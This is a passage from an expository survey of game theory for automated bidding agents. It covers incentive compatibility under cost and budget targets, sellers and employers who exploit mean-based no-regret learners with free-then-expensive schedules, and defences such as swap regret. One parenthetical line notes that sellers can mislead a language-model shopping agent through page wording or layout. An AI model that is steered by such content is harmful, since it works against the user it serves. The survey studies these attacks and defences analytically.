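When the agents can settle on more than one outcome, the strict criterion can count honesty as a failure even if lying leaves the possible outcomes unchanged. In the budget example, declaring 19.99 allows the same two outcomes as declaring the true budget of 20. Honesty still fails because the criterion compares its worst outcome, worth 42.1, with the lie's best outcome, worth 72.1.

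Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, propose two milder criteria. A risk-averse advertiser compares the worst outcome of honesty with the worst outcome of each lie, and an optimistic advertiser compares the best outcomes. Both criteria let an advertiser rank all possible reports consistently. In the budget example, the risk-averse advertiser should declare 10, which raises the worst outcome from 42.1 to 72.1, while the optimistic advertiser has no reason to lie.

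Liaw and Zhu prove that second-price auctions satisfy both criteria for advertisers with cost targets, provided advertisers can misreport only by declaring a target below their true one. They exclude higher targets because the advertiser could end up overpaying. The result holds for any number of advertisers if agents can bid separately on each query, and for two advertisers under uniform bidding.

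For the risk-averse criterion with separate bids, the proof starts from the worst honest outcome. It lowers the advertiser's target and gives rivals the queries that the advertiser would no longer bid enough to win. It then lets the winner of each query bid without limit, so nobody can win more than they already have. The result is an equilibrium after the lie that is no better for the advertiser than the honest one. The proof depends on such extreme bids being plausible. They cost the winner nothing as long as rivals keep bidding low, but a cautious designer might not allow them.

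*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* has an example with targets that seems to contradict this theorem. Three queries are worth 40, 30 and 20 to advertiser 1, and 10, 13 and 100 to advertiser 2. Advertiser 1's true target is to pay at most 0.6 per unit of value, and advertiser 2's is 0.7. According to the paper, advertiser 1 is certain to win the first two queries if it declares 0.4, but might win only the first if it truthfully declares 0.6.

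The two papers differ on how low an agent may bid. The argument for certainty assumes bids of at least 1 per unit of value, whereas Liaw and Zhu allow bids as low as the declared target. If advertiser 1's agent bids 0.4 per unit and the rival's agent bids 2, the rival wins everything for 36, well within the rival's target. Advertiser 1 would have to pay 20 for the first query, but its declared target allows only 16, so the lie guarantees nothing under Liaw and Zhu's assumption.

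Liaw and Zhu leave out advertisers who have only a budget. Their agents may sensibly bid below the target or value to make the money last, so the model has no natural lower limit on bids. Without any limits, each advertiser's best outcome is to win everything and its worst is to win nothing, whatever budget it declares, so the milder criteria can't distinguish honest reports from false ones.

### What strategic budgets cost the market

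Unlike the advertisers in these models, most businesses mind spending their whole budget. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023) model advertisers who value money as well as clicks, with each extra click worth no more than the last. Their bidding agents accept only a budget and a maximum bid, which can't describe these preferences, so an advertiser may have no truthful report to make. Feng and colleagues therefore ask how much value the market loses when every advertiser chooses its report strategically.

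Suppose a first-price market sells a single kind of ad space, worth 10 to one advertiser and 5 to another, and both could afford to spend more than that. If they declare only budgets, their agents spend them in full and divide the space in proportion to spending. Declaring 10 and 5 would be a mistake, since the first advertiser would pay 10 for two thirds of the space, worth 6.67. In equilibrium they declare 2.22 and 1.11, divide the space the same way, and gain 4.44 and 0.56 after paying. The space is worth 8.33 to them in total, compared with 10 if the first advertiser had all of it.

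Feng and colleagues measure value by liquid welfare, the total amount advertisers would be willing to pay for what they get. They prove that the market achieves at least half of the best possible value in a pure Nash equilibrium, where advertisers don't randomise their declarations. If advertisers randomise, or don't know each other's preferences, it still achieves at least a quarter of the best possible expected value.

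To see why, consider an advertiser who gets much less than it would in the best allocation. If prices are low, it could profit by declaring a larger budget, so the situation isn't an equilibrium. If prices are high, other advertisers must be paying them, and they can't be paying more than their ads are worth to them. Those advertisers therefore get plenty of value, even though the first one gets little.

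These guarantees hold only if advertisers can declare a budget, though they don't require a maximum bid. If advertisers can declare only a maximum bid, the share of value the market achieves can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of advertisers. An advertiser unsure of the competition can then avoid an unexpectedly large bill only by bidding low everywhere.

### How often do advertisers misreport?

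None of these papers measures how often real advertisers misreport to gain an advantage. The evidence that misreporting can benefit an advertiser comes from proofs, worked examples and simulations.

In *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Li and Tang (2022) use constructed and numerical examples to show that an advertiser in second-price auctions can win more value by demanding a higher return on spending. They argue that second-price rules give a misleading sense of security because, although no agent gains immediately by changing its bids, a new target can set off a chain of responses that moves the whole market to a different equilibrium.

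Their other results suggest that advertisers would have trouble deliberately finding profitable lies. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can even approximate an equilibrium in every case. Small changes in the inputs can greatly change what an advertiser wins. A/B tests, which compare two settings on separate groups, give biased results because the groups compete in the same auctions. First-price auctions mostly avoid these problems.

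Even a report known to be false may simply be a mistake. Li and Tang cite laboratory experiments in which people's bids in second-price auctions were far from truthful, even though the rules gave them no reason to misstate their values.

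## How can a counterpart exploit an agent that was honestly instructed?

An advertiser who tells its agent the truth can still lose money to a seller who knows how the agent learns. The seller doesn't need false reports or access to the agent's code. It only has to choose today's prices for their effect on what the agent does later. (Sellers can also mislead a shopping agent built on a language model through the wording or layout of a page, which is a different weakness.)

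Mean-based agents choose actions by their total past payoffs, so a counterpart can exploit them by being generous early and then overcharging for a long time.

### Free at first, expensive later

Braverman and colleagues work through an example in which a seller offers a buyer one item in each of T rounds. In any round, the buyer values the item at 1/4 with probability 1/2, at 1/2 with probability 1/4, and at 1 with probability 1/4. The buyer's agent knows the current value and learns separately for each value. The mathematics is the same if one of three buyers, each with a fixed value, turns up at random in each round.

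Auctions with a single bidder can occur in practice. For example, a start-up may be the only company bidding on searches for its own name, while the search engine adjusts the reserve price in response to past bids. Braverman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that reserve prices in such auctions change over time.

A seller that sticks to one price can earn at most T/4 over T rounds, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. A price of 1/4 always sells, a price of 1/2 sells half of the time, and a price of 1 sells a quarter of the time, so each brings in an average of 1/4 per round.

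Suppose instead that the agent can bid 0 or 1. A bid of 0 costs nothing and wins nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the last 600. The table shows what bidding 1 throughout would have earned if the buyer had the same value in every round. The real totals are smaller, because each value comes up in only some rounds, but they reach zero at the same points.

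| After round | Value 1/4 | Value 1/2 | Value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| 800 | 0 | 200 | 600 |
| 1,000 | −150 | 100 | 600 |
| 1,200 | −300 | 0 | 600 |

The agent bids 1 as long as that bid's total earnings at the current value are above zero, which is what a bid of 0 has earned. When its value is 1/4, it gains 1/4 per round while the item is free, then loses 3/4 per round once it has to pay 1, and it stops bidding 1 after round 800. When its value is 1/2, it gains and loses at the same rate, so it keeps paying twice what the item is worth until the end. When its value is 1, it never loses by buying.

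The seller therefore sells in every round from 601 to 800 and earns 200. From round 801 on, it sells only when the value is 1/2 or 1, half of the time, and earns another 200, for a total of 400, or T/3.

When the price jumps, the agent can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly. Braverman and colleagues argue that the decision to stop buying is obvious only to someone who knows the price schedule.

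The buyer isn't necessarily worse off in this example. It gains 150 in total, the same as at a fixed price of 1/2, whereas it would have gained 300 at a fixed price of 1/4 and nothing at 1. The seller earns 100 more than at a fixed price of 1/2, entirely by selling the item more often. But a more elaborate price schedule leaves the buyer with almost nothing.

### Taking nearly all of the buyer's value

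Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can collect almost everything the item is worth to a mean-based buyer. For any ε above zero, some schedule earns at least

(1 − ε) × (average value) × T,

minus an amount that becomes negligible relative to T. In the example this means revenue close to T/2, twice what the best fixed price earns.

The schedule offers the agent several options. Each starts out useless, then becomes free, and finally costs 1. With ε = 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, there are 22 options, and the first three look like this:

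| Option | Gives nothing | Free | Costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | rounds 1–1,000 | from round 1,001 |
| 2 | rounds 1–1,000 | rounds 1,001–1,900 | from round 1,901 |
| 3 | rounds 1–1,900 | rounds 1,901–2,710 | from round 2,711 |

If a buyer's value is always 1/2, option 1 has a total of 500 by round 1,000. Option 1 then loses 1/2 per round while option 2 gains 1/2 per round, so the two totals meet after 500 more rounds. The agent pays 1 in each of those 500 rounds, then switches to option 2, which stays free for another 400 rounds. When option 2 starts to cost money, option 3 becomes free, and the cycle repeats at nine tenths of its previous length.

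The agent's payments are 500, then 450, then 405, and so on. With enough options, they add up to nearly 5,000, or 1/2 per round. For a buyer whose value is 1/4, the payments start at 250 and add up to nearly 2,500. In each case, the buyer pays about what the item is worth to it. The seller can set the schedule in advance without knowing anything about the buyer's values.

Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that no real auction looks like this. The schedule also works only if the agent is willing to bid 1 for something worth less than 1 to its user.

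### If the agent never overbids

An agent that refuses to bid above its user's value is much harder to exploit, but the seller can still beat the best fixed price. Take the same three values and 1,200 rounds. A bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2. A bid of 1/4 wins nothing for the first 400 rounds, after which it wins and costs 1/4. (The seller charges slightly less than the bid, so that a buyer whose value equals its bid still prefers to win.)

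When its value is 1/4, the agent buys in the last 800 rounds. When its value is 1/2, it bids 1/2 at first and switches to 1/4 as soon as the lower bid starts winning. When its value is 1, it keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because bidding 1/2 earns 1/2 per round from the start, while bidding 1/4 earns 3/4 per round but only from round 401, so its total doesn't catch up until round 1,200. In the last 800 rounds, the agent therefore overpays by 1/4 whenever its value is 1.

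Allowing for how often each value occurs, the seller expects 100 from rounds with value 1/4, 100 from those with value 1/2 and 150 from those with value 1. The total is 350, or 7T/24, which is more than the 300 from a fixed price.

To find the most that a seller can earn in this way, let qᵢ be the probability of value vᵢ, xᵢ how often the buyer gets the item when its value is vᵢ, and uᵢ its average gain. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller's best revenue per round is the maximum of

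Σᵢ qᵢ (vᵢ xᵢ − uᵢ), subject to uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ) xⱼ whenever vᵢ > vⱼ,

where no uᵢ is negative and each xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. In an auction where truth-telling is optimal, the constraint would be stricter: uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ) xⱼ + uⱼ. A buyer with a high value could imitate one with a low value, and would then get everything the low-value buyer gets as well as the difference in value. A no-regret agent is sure only to do as well as it would have done with a single bid held throughout. It may miss the gain uⱼ that the low-value buyer made by changing its bid at the right time.

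In the example, the maximum is exactly 7/24. The general solution is a first-price auction with a reserve price that falls over time, a far more ordinary arrangement than the 22 options. For some distributions of values, this auction earns the seller many times what the best fixed price would, but only a small fraction of the buyer's total value.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

Similar exploitation is possible in games other than auctions. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game in which the counterpart can get more than its Stackelberg value against a mean-based agent by changing strategy halfway, instead of committing to one strategy throughout. Here is that game, with one small payoff set at 0.1 and the counterpart's payoff listed first in each cell.

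| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The counterpart would like to play down while the agent plays right, which earns the counterpart 2. But if the counterpart committed to playing down most of the time, the agent would play middle. To make right the agent's best reply, the counterpart would have to play up at least half the time, and its losses from up would then cancel its gains from down. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

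Now suppose the counterpart plays up for 1,000 rounds and then down for 1,000. The agent's running totals are as follows.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | The agent then plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | −1,000 | 0 | left, for 100 more rounds |
| 1,100 | 0 | −900 | 0 | right, until the end |
| 2,000 | −900 | 0 | 0 | |

The counterpart earns 2 in each of the last 900 rounds and nothing before that, an average of 0.9 per round. It still plays up half of the time, but only while the agent is playing left, when playing up doesn't reduce the counterpart's payoff. Middle is the agent's best reply throughout the second half, but it would have lost so much in the first half that its total stays below that of right. Hartline attributes the weakness to stale cumulative averages.

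Deng and colleagues identify three situations in which no such trick can beat the Stackelberg value. In the first, the agent has low swap regret, though this defence has drawbacks of its own. In the second, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. In the third, the agent has only two actions, so low regret implies low swap regret. For instance, the seller who could skimp or take care can't average more than 2.5 against a buyer's agent that chooses between small and large orders.

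The buyer's agent in the first auction could also choose between just two bids, and the seller still earned more than the best fixed price would have brought in. But that agent chose a bid separately for each of three possible values, and the seller couldn't see which value it had. Deng and colleagues' theorem covers games without this kind of private information.

They also describe exploiting a mean-based agent in general as a steering problem. The agent's running totals, one for each action, are enough to predict what it will do next, and each move by the counterpart changes them. The counterpart looks for the most profitable way to move the totals over time. To carry this out, it has to know what every action is worth to the agent, but not the agent's exact learning rule.

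### An employer who stops paying

An agent that sells work has the same weakness. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) study an employer who can see whether a job succeeded but not how much effort the worker put in. The worker chooses effort by a mean-based rule. They have human workers in mind, but the theory applies equally to software that decides how much time or computing power to put into each job.

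In their main example, a success is worth 1 to the employer.

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

Under a fixed contract, the employer must pay 1/3 per success to get medium effort and 2/3 for high effort. It keeps 1/3 per round in both cases, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

An employer who knows how the worker learns can do better. For the first 600 rounds, it pays slightly more than 2/3 per success, the worker makes a high effort, and the employer earns about 200. The worker's running totals for medium and high effort are then both about 100, and the employer stops paying. Without pay, the worker loses 1/2 per round at high effort but only 1/6 at medium effort, so it drops to medium effort and continues for the remaining 600 rounds, until the total for medium effort falls to zero. The employer keeps everything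 from these successes and earns another 300.

The employer ends up with 500 and the worker with roughly nothing. The worker would have earned 200 under the fixed contract for high effort, but also nothing under the one for medium effort.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this kind of plan is the best an employer can do when the work can only succeed or fail. The employer pays a constant amount for part of the time and then nothing, while the worker shifts to actions that take less and less effort. The worker responds to average pay so far, so money paid early keeps effort high for longer than the same money paid late. The employer can find the best plan quickly by checking each pair of starting and finishing effort levels. With more than two possible outcomes, stopping pay abruptly isn't always best. In one example it earns the employer at most 0.753 per round, while a less abrupt plan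 earns 0.764.

An exploited worker can end up better off, unlike the buyer who loses everything to the schedule of 22 options. Suppose a success is worth 60 dollars. Making no effort costs the worker nothing and never succeeds. Low effort costs 1.90 dollars and succeeds 20% of the time, medium effort costs 13.90 dollars and succeeds 50% of the time, and high effort costs 38.90 dollars and always succeeds.

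| | Employer, per job | Worker, per job |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed contract: 9.50 dollars per success | 10.10 | 0 |
| 50 dollars per success for 80% of the jobs, then nothing | 14.00 | 6.10 |

The best fixed contract gets only low effort from the worker. An employer who plans to stop paying later can afford to pay for high effort at first, and the worker's early earnings exceed the later losses. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such cases survive small changes in the payoffs, so they aren't rare coincidences. In their construction, the number of possible actions and the factors by which both sides gain can grow without limit. A worker who was harder to exploit would have received the fixed contract and earned nothing.

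### An uncertain end date

These schemes depend on the counterpart knowing when the dealings will end. In the example with 1,200 rounds, the employer has earned 200 after 600 rounds, the same as under a fixed contract, so it would have gained nothing from its generosity if the work ended there. The worker stops making any effort after round 1,200, so an employer who still paid nothing would fall behind the fixed contract after round 1,500.

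The employer could start paying again, but it would first have to rebuild the worker's running totals. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this limits how long the employer can stay ahead. No plan can guarantee a given percentage advantage over the best fixed contract, however small, at every possible end date if the latest date is late enough relative to the earliest. If the employer can gain from exploitation when the end date is known, it can still gain when the date is uncertain within a limited range, but its advantage shrinks as that range widens.

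A company that lets its agent run indefinitely is therefore harder to exploit than one that runs a campaign with published dates. None of these papers documents such exploitation in a real market.

### Why low regret is no protection

The agents in these examples have almost no regret. The table compares what each agent earned with what it would have earned from the best single action, and from a well-timed change of action, given the same prices or moves by the counterpart. The auction figures assume the value is 1/2 in every round.

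| | The agent earned | Best single action | One well-timed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer in the free-then-expensive auction | 0 | 0 | 300, by not buying after round 600 |
| Agent in the up-then-down game | 0 | 0 | 1,100, by switching from left to middle |
| Worker in the example with 1,200 rounds | 0 | 0 | 100, by stopping work when the pay stops |

The agent's regret stays low because each counterpart arranges the rounds so that any single action would do badly if the agent used it throughout. The last column doesn't show what a better agent would have earned, because a seller would have used a different schedule against an agent that stopped buying when the price rose.

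Low regret protects the agent in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The agent is guaranteed its fair share (the value of the game) minus its regret, so the counterpart can get at most its own fair share plus that regret. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) ask how much of that extra a counterpart can collect. They study regularised learners, such as multiplicative weights, which choose the mix of actions that would have maximised past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions.

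A counterpart can profit from a learning agent in two ways. It can play its safest fixed strategy and benefit while the agent is still learning to avoid bad actions. This gain is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, so slow learners lose more. This approach doesn't work in rock-paper-scissors, where all of the agent's actions do equally well against the safest strategy. The counterpart can instead alternate between two strategies, so that the agent is always adapting to the one it has just stopped using. This gain is proportional to ηT, so fast learners lose more.

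Ignoring constants that depend on the game, an agent with a learning rate of 0.001 loses about 1,000 in each way over a million rounds. At a rate of 0.01, it loses about 100 in the first way and 10,000 in the second. Its total loss over T rounds is smallest when the learning rate η is near 1/√T, and its loss per round then shrinks toward zero as T grows, whereas the counterpart's advantage per round in the auctions and contracts doesn't shrink.

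In the free-then-expensive auction, the seller gains 100 from an agent that has no regret, because the agent is predictable. A user who monitored only regret would see nothing wrong. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe an agent's regret as a reservoir that a strategic opponent can tap, and they cite the work on auctions and contracts as further examples. Their description is accurate for zero-sum games, but it doesn't explain the seller's gain in this auction.

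### How hard is it to find the best plan?

In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show that the counterpart's best plan can be hard to compute when the game isn't zero-sum. Even if the counterpart knows both sides' payoffs and the agent's exact learning rule, no fast algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP). Earlier work proved a similar result for multiplicative weights. The new result covers a broad class of mean-based rules and also allows the counterpart to randomise.

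The proof turns a known hard problem into a game. The problem is to find a large set of points in a network, no two of which are connected. The counterpart must spend rounds "activating" a point before it can "harvest" that point for a reward. If it activates two connected points, the agent switches to an action that limits the reward. A counterpart that could plan nearly perfectly could therefore also solve the network problem.

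In zero-sum games, the counterpart can plan easily by playing the best reply to the agent's current probabilities in every round. Its total payoff will then fall short of the best possible by no more than the agent's regret.

The hardness result offers users little protection, because it shows only that nearly optimal plans are hard to compute in the worst case. A counterpart can make money without the best plan, and the seller's schedule and the employer's abrupt stop are easy to compute.

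## Which learning rules resist exploitation, and what do they cost?

A mean-based agent is exploitable because it adds up each action's payoffs over all past rounds, regardless of which action it played in them. Rules that keep a separate tally for the rounds in which each action was played resist this kind of exploitation. They need more rounds to learn, and they sometimes miss profits that an exploitable agent would have made.

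### Swap regret

Unlike ordinary regret, swap regret allows a different replacement for each action the agent used. In the same notation as before, swap regret per round is

Swap regret = (1/n) [ max_f Σᵢ uᵢ(f(aᵢ)) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) ],

where f can be any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. Ordinary regret covers only the rules that replace every action with the same one, so an agent with low swap regret also has low regret.

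The two measures differ sharply in the up-then-down game, where the counterpart played up for 1,000 rounds and then down for 1,000. The table groups the rounds by the agent's action and shows what each possible action would have earned in each group.

| Rounds in which the agent played | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (1,000 up, 100 down) | 0 | −900 | 0 |
| Right (900 down) | −900 | 900 | 0 |
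| All 2,000 | −900 | 0 | 0 |

The agent earned nothing in total. No single action, played in every round, would have earned more, so its regret is zero. But if it had played middle every time it played right, it would have earned 900, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round.

An agent with low swap regret compares each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which it played that action. When it switches to right, it therefore starts a new comparison, and Hartline points out that middle looks attractive right away. The agent soon moves to middle, where the counterpart loses 2 per round.

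If all the agents in a game have low swap regret, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by replacing any of their actions with another. This condition is stricter than that of a coarse correlated equilibrium. The pattern in which two bidders always bid the same amount as each other (0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73) fails the stricter condition, because a bidder who added a cent to every bid would win every auction and nearly double their profit.

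### Why the counterpart can't do better than commit

A counterpart can't durably average more than its Stackelberg value, V, against an agent with low swap regret. To prove this, Deng and colleagues take all the rounds in which the agent played some action b. Let α be the counterpart's mix of moves in those rounds. If swap regret is zero, b was a best reply to α, since otherwise the agent would have earned more by replacing b with another action. The counterpart could therefore have committed to α and received the same average payoff, so this average is at most V. This is true for every action the agent used, so the counterpart's overall average is also at most V.

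If swap regret is r per round instead of zero, the counterpart can earn at most V + Cr per round on average, where C is a constant that depends on the game. Hartline gives an example in which C is large, shown here with a small payoff of 0.01 and the counterpart's payoff listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Right is the agent's best reply whenever the counterpart plays up with any positive probability, so the counterpart's Stackelberg value is 0. But if the counterpart always plays up and the agent plays left half of the time, the agent loses only 0.005 per round while the counterpart gains 0.5. C is 100 in this game, so the guarantee is weak until swap regret is far below 0.01. The user loses almost nothing in the meantime, though, so a slow guarantee doesn't necessarily do the user much harm.

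Low swap regret is also necessary to resist exploitation. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove that if a learning rule has a total swap regret of R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a counterpart can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value. In each round of this game, the counterpart earns half of what the agent would gain from the best replacement rule, so it earns R/2 in total by producing that sequence. If it committed to a strategy instead, the agent would learn the best reply and no replacement would help, so the counterpart's Stackelberg value is zero. In the run in the table above, such a counterpart would earn 450.

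These results are for one counterpart and one agent. With more agents, the Stackelberg value is no longer a reliable benchmark. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret agents in which the counterpart earns less than that value.

### Converting an ordinary learner

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret rule into one with low swap regret. The agent runs one copy of the original rule for each of its actions, and each copy learns what to play in place of the action assigned to it.

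Suppose an agent chooses between a high and a low bid. The copy for the high bid currently recommends bidding high with probability 0.8, and the copy for the low bid recommends it with probability 0.4. The agent looks for a probability p of bidding high that stays the same when it follows the copies' recommendations:

p = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p).

The solution is p = 2/3. After the round, the agent gives each copy the payoffs of both bids, multiplied by 2/3 for the high bid's copy and by 1/3 for the low bid's copy.

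Because of this balance, the agent could instead pick a copy with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and do what it recommends. The copies' scaled earnings therefore add up to the agent's own. Each copy has low regret, so no fixed replacement for its action would have done much better than the copy. Adding these bounds across the copies shows that no set of replacements would have done much better than the agent.

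Limiting swap regret slows learning. For an agent with k actions, Hartline's bound on swap regret is √k times the bound on ordinary regret, or 2h√(k ln k / n) per round after n rounds, where h is the maximum payoff. With 100 possible bids, the swap-regret bound is about 4% of the maximum payoff after a million auctions. It takes 100 million auctions to fall to 0.4%, a level the ordinary-regret bound reaches after one million. These are worst-case guarantees, and an agent may do better in practice.

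In the game with the payoff of 0.01, the agent must reduce its swap regret to 0.001 to hold the counterpart to 0.1 per round. By the same formula, this takes about 5.5 million rounds if the agent has to allow for payoffs of up to 1, but only about 550 if it knows its payoffs never exceed 0.01.

An agent with only two actions doesn't need the conversion. The only replacement rules that would change its play are always playing the first action, always playing the second, and exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so it is small whenever ordinary regret is small.

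### Not regretting a lower value

An agent whose user's value changes from round to round needs a different defence. In the free-then-expensive auction, the agent had only two bids, so low swap regret for each value did not protect it. After round 800, it had learned to stop buying when its value was 1/4, but it kept paying 1 until the end when its value was 1/2.

As a remedy, Braverman and colleagues propose an agent that also has no regret relative to acting as if its value were lower. If the buyer with value 1/2 had acted throughout like the buyer with value 1/4, it would have gained 300 while the item was free and lost 100 before it stopped buying, for a net gain of 200 instead of nothing.

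The agent keeps a separate learner for each value. The learner for 1/4 chooses only among the bids. The learner for 1/2 can also do whatever the learner for 1/4 would do in that round. The learner for 1 can copy either of the other two. Since a learner can copy only those with lower values, any chain of copying ends in a bid.

With the new options, the buyer gains at least as much as it would by imitating a buyer with a lower value, apart from a small amount of regret. This restores the stricter constraint that a truthful auction has to satisfy.

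The constraint limits the seller's revenue because it means the whole series of auctions can be reduced to one truthful sale. The seller could ask the buyer to report a value, pick a past round at random, and treat the buyer as it treated a buyer with that value in that round. The buyer would have no reason to understate their value. No truthful sale to a single buyer earns more on average than the best fixed price, so the seller's revenue over 1,200 rounds is at most about 300, compared with 400 from the mean-based agent.

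Braverman and colleagues extend the result to several bidders, but each agent must also have no regret about not acting as if its bidder's value were higher. If every bidder uses such an agent, the auctioneer can do no better than repeat the best one-round auction. Requiring every bidder to use one is a strong condition, because each bidder controls only their own agent.

### Other games with private information

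Mansour and colleagues ask what protects an agent in any game where it knows something the counterpart doesn't. They use a simpler version of the same auction, in which the buyer's value is 1/4 or 1/2 with equal probability, to show that low swap regret for each value isn't enough.

The best fixed price earns 300. Under the changing price, both types of buyer behave as before, so the low-value buyer pays 1/4 per item on average and the high-value buyer pays 1/2. The seller collects 100 from the low-value buyer and 300 from the high-value buyer, for a total of 400. (The paper gives 450 because it has the low-value buyer stop at round 900, not 800.) This lets the seller charge each type a different average price without knowing which type it faces. Mansour and colleagues prove that a counterpart can never do better against such an agent than if it could see the agent's value and commit to a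 separate strategy for each value. In this auction, that would earn 450.

Polytope swap regret solves this by applying the replacements to whole plans, which specify an action for every possible value. "Buy at either value" is one plan and "buy only at 1/2" is another. Any observed mixture of actions may be consistent with several mixtures of plans, and the measure uses the one with the lowest regret. An agent that keeps this regret low limits the counterpart to its Stackelberg value.

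The obvious way to do so is to run a swap-regret rule that treats every plan as a separate action, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of values. With 100 bids and three values there are a million plans, and by Hartline's formula the agent would need about 30 billion rounds to get the guarantee that an agent with 100 actions gets after a million rounds. A weaker measure, linear swap regret, is easier to minimize but insufficient. In one game that Mansour and colleagues found by computer search, the counterpart still averaged 0.7575 per round against such an agent, above the Stackelberg value of 0.74.

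*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces profile swap regret, a measure that avoids the explosion because it depends only on the average joint pattern of play. This pattern can be divided into parts in which both sides play fixed strategies. For each division, one can calculate how much the agent would have gained in total by playing its best reply in each part. Profile swap regret is the smallest such total across all divisions. Keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent exploitation, and the paper's algorithm does so in reasonable computing time. Over T rounds, the counterpart's total gain above its Stackelberg value is at most proportional to √(dT), where d measures the size of the game.

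Low profile swap regret is enough only if the agent observes what the counterpart does, and not just what each of its own actions would have earned. An agent that sees only those earnings needs low polytope swap regret. The algorithm keeps profile swap regret low, but calculating that regret from a record of play is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. An auditor with the logs but not the code might therefore be unable to check whether an agent had the protection its supplier advertised.

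### Is resistance always worth having?

The Stackelberg value limits what the counterpart gets, but it doesn't guarantee the user anything. For example, the worker who first received 50 dollars per success and then nothing earned more than a worker with low swap regret would have.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compare learning rules for a user who knows their own payoffs but not the counterpart's. The counterpart sees the rule and plays the most profitable response. One rule dominates another if the user does at least as well with it whatever the counterpart's payoffs are, and substantially better in at least one case. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

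In some games, another rule dominates multiplicative weights, so a user there could switch without risking a worse long-run result, but no rule dominates one with low swap regret in any game. All rules with low swap regret let the counterpart bring about exactly the same long-run patterns of play. Every other no-regret rule allows those patterns and possibly more.

This doesn't make low swap regret the best choice for everyone. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal rules, and the rule that dominates multiplicative weights often doesn't have low swap regret. A user who has a good idea of what the counterpart wants could start with the patterns that low swap regret allows and add others that would benefit both sides. The worker, for example, might want to allow the pattern in which generous pay comes first. In the cases the paper characterises, the resulting rule is Pareto-optimal as long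 as the additions leave the set of worst outcomes for the user unchanged.

### Does noise protect an agent?

Real agents often work with imprecise payoffs, such as estimated click rates, which might make them harder to steer. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) tests this idea in zero-sum games. Its agents are again regularised learners, but they see noisy running totals of payoffs and reduce their learning rate over time.

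Noise doesn't prevent exploitation, but under fairly general conditions it limits how much a counterpart can gain with one fixed strategy: the total gain above the value of the game stays below a constant. The counterpart can do better by learning which actions the noise makes the agent favour. Suppose a goalkeeper's faulty records leave them diving left more often than right against a kicker who favours neither side. The kicker can then gain by aiming right slightly more often, as long as the change is too small to alter the goalkeeper's habit. If the goalkeeper favours neither side, the kicker may still be able to profit by alternating sides and staying ahead of the goalkeeper's adjustments.

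If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far, these methods can earn an amount that grows like √T over T rounds, the same growth as without noise. This result does not justify relying on noise in auctions and contracts, where a counterpart can gain far more.

### Resistant agents and dishonest users

None of these rules stops users from misinforming their own agents. Kolumbus and Nisan's results on misreporting hold for all no-regret agents in games where average play has only one possible limit, so they cover agents with low swap regret, which are a type of no-regret agent. Users gained by lying in the matching-pennies and dominant-strategy games, where even multiplicative-weights agents had low swap regret because each agent had only two actions.

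The theorem permits this because it caps a player's payoff at the Stackelberg value, which a user can reach by lying. In the dominant-strategy game, exaggeration moves the row user's payoff towards that value. The column agent's resistance to exploitation doesn't prevent this, because the agent is learning the best reply to what the row agent does.

Conversely, a learning rule can give users a reason to be honest while leaving them open to exploitation. When two users bid through mean-based agents in first-price auctions for a single item, neither has a lasting reason to lie, provided the bids settle. But a seller can exploit the same agents by starting generously and raising the price later.

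## When is it best to be honest with one's agent, and do guardrails change that?

An advertiser who valued a conversion at 10 dollars made 60 dollars more by declaring 5, because its agent kept only the average cost below the declared figure. Firms in the quantity game also gained by lying, although their agents had no such flaw. Dube proposes a single condition for when honesty is best. It applies to any agent in any market, as long as everyone else's behaviour stays the same.

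Dube treats an agent as a fixed rule that turns a report into an action. If the user reports t, the agent plays π(t). An action is reachable if some report leads to it. Let v be the user's true value and U(a) the user's average payoff from action a. Within-range regret is

W = (highest U(a) over all reachable actions a) − U(π(v)).

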